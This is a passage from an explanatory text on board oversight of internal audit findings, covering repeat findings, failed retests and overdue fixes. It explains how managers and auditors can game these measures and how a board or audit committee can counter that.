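| Repeat findings, where the same problem returns | Describe the old problem in new words, or keep auditors away from the area | Match findings by cause, and report which areas they have audited again |
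| Fixes that fail a retest | Delay reporting a difficult fix as complete, or press for an easy retest | Choose the retest themselves, and report how many fixes are still waiting for one |

Suppose a developer has 20 serious findings and six are past their deadlines. If managers extend four of those deadlines, the board sees the number overdue fall to two, although six findings are still past their original deadlines. The board should also see how late each finding is, because one that is a week overdue is less worrying than one that is two years overdue.

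A low number of failed retests can mean that problems are being fixed, or that the auditors did few retests. Two failures in 4 retests is a much worse result than two in 40. A rise in repeat findings is also ambiguous, because auditors who recheck old problems more often will find more that persist.

Auditors can game these measures as well. If their bonuses depend on how many findings the company closes, they have a reason to report small problems that are easy to fix and to retest leniently. The audit committee can guard against this by not tying auditors' pay to closure rates and by having an outsider repeat a few of the year's retests.
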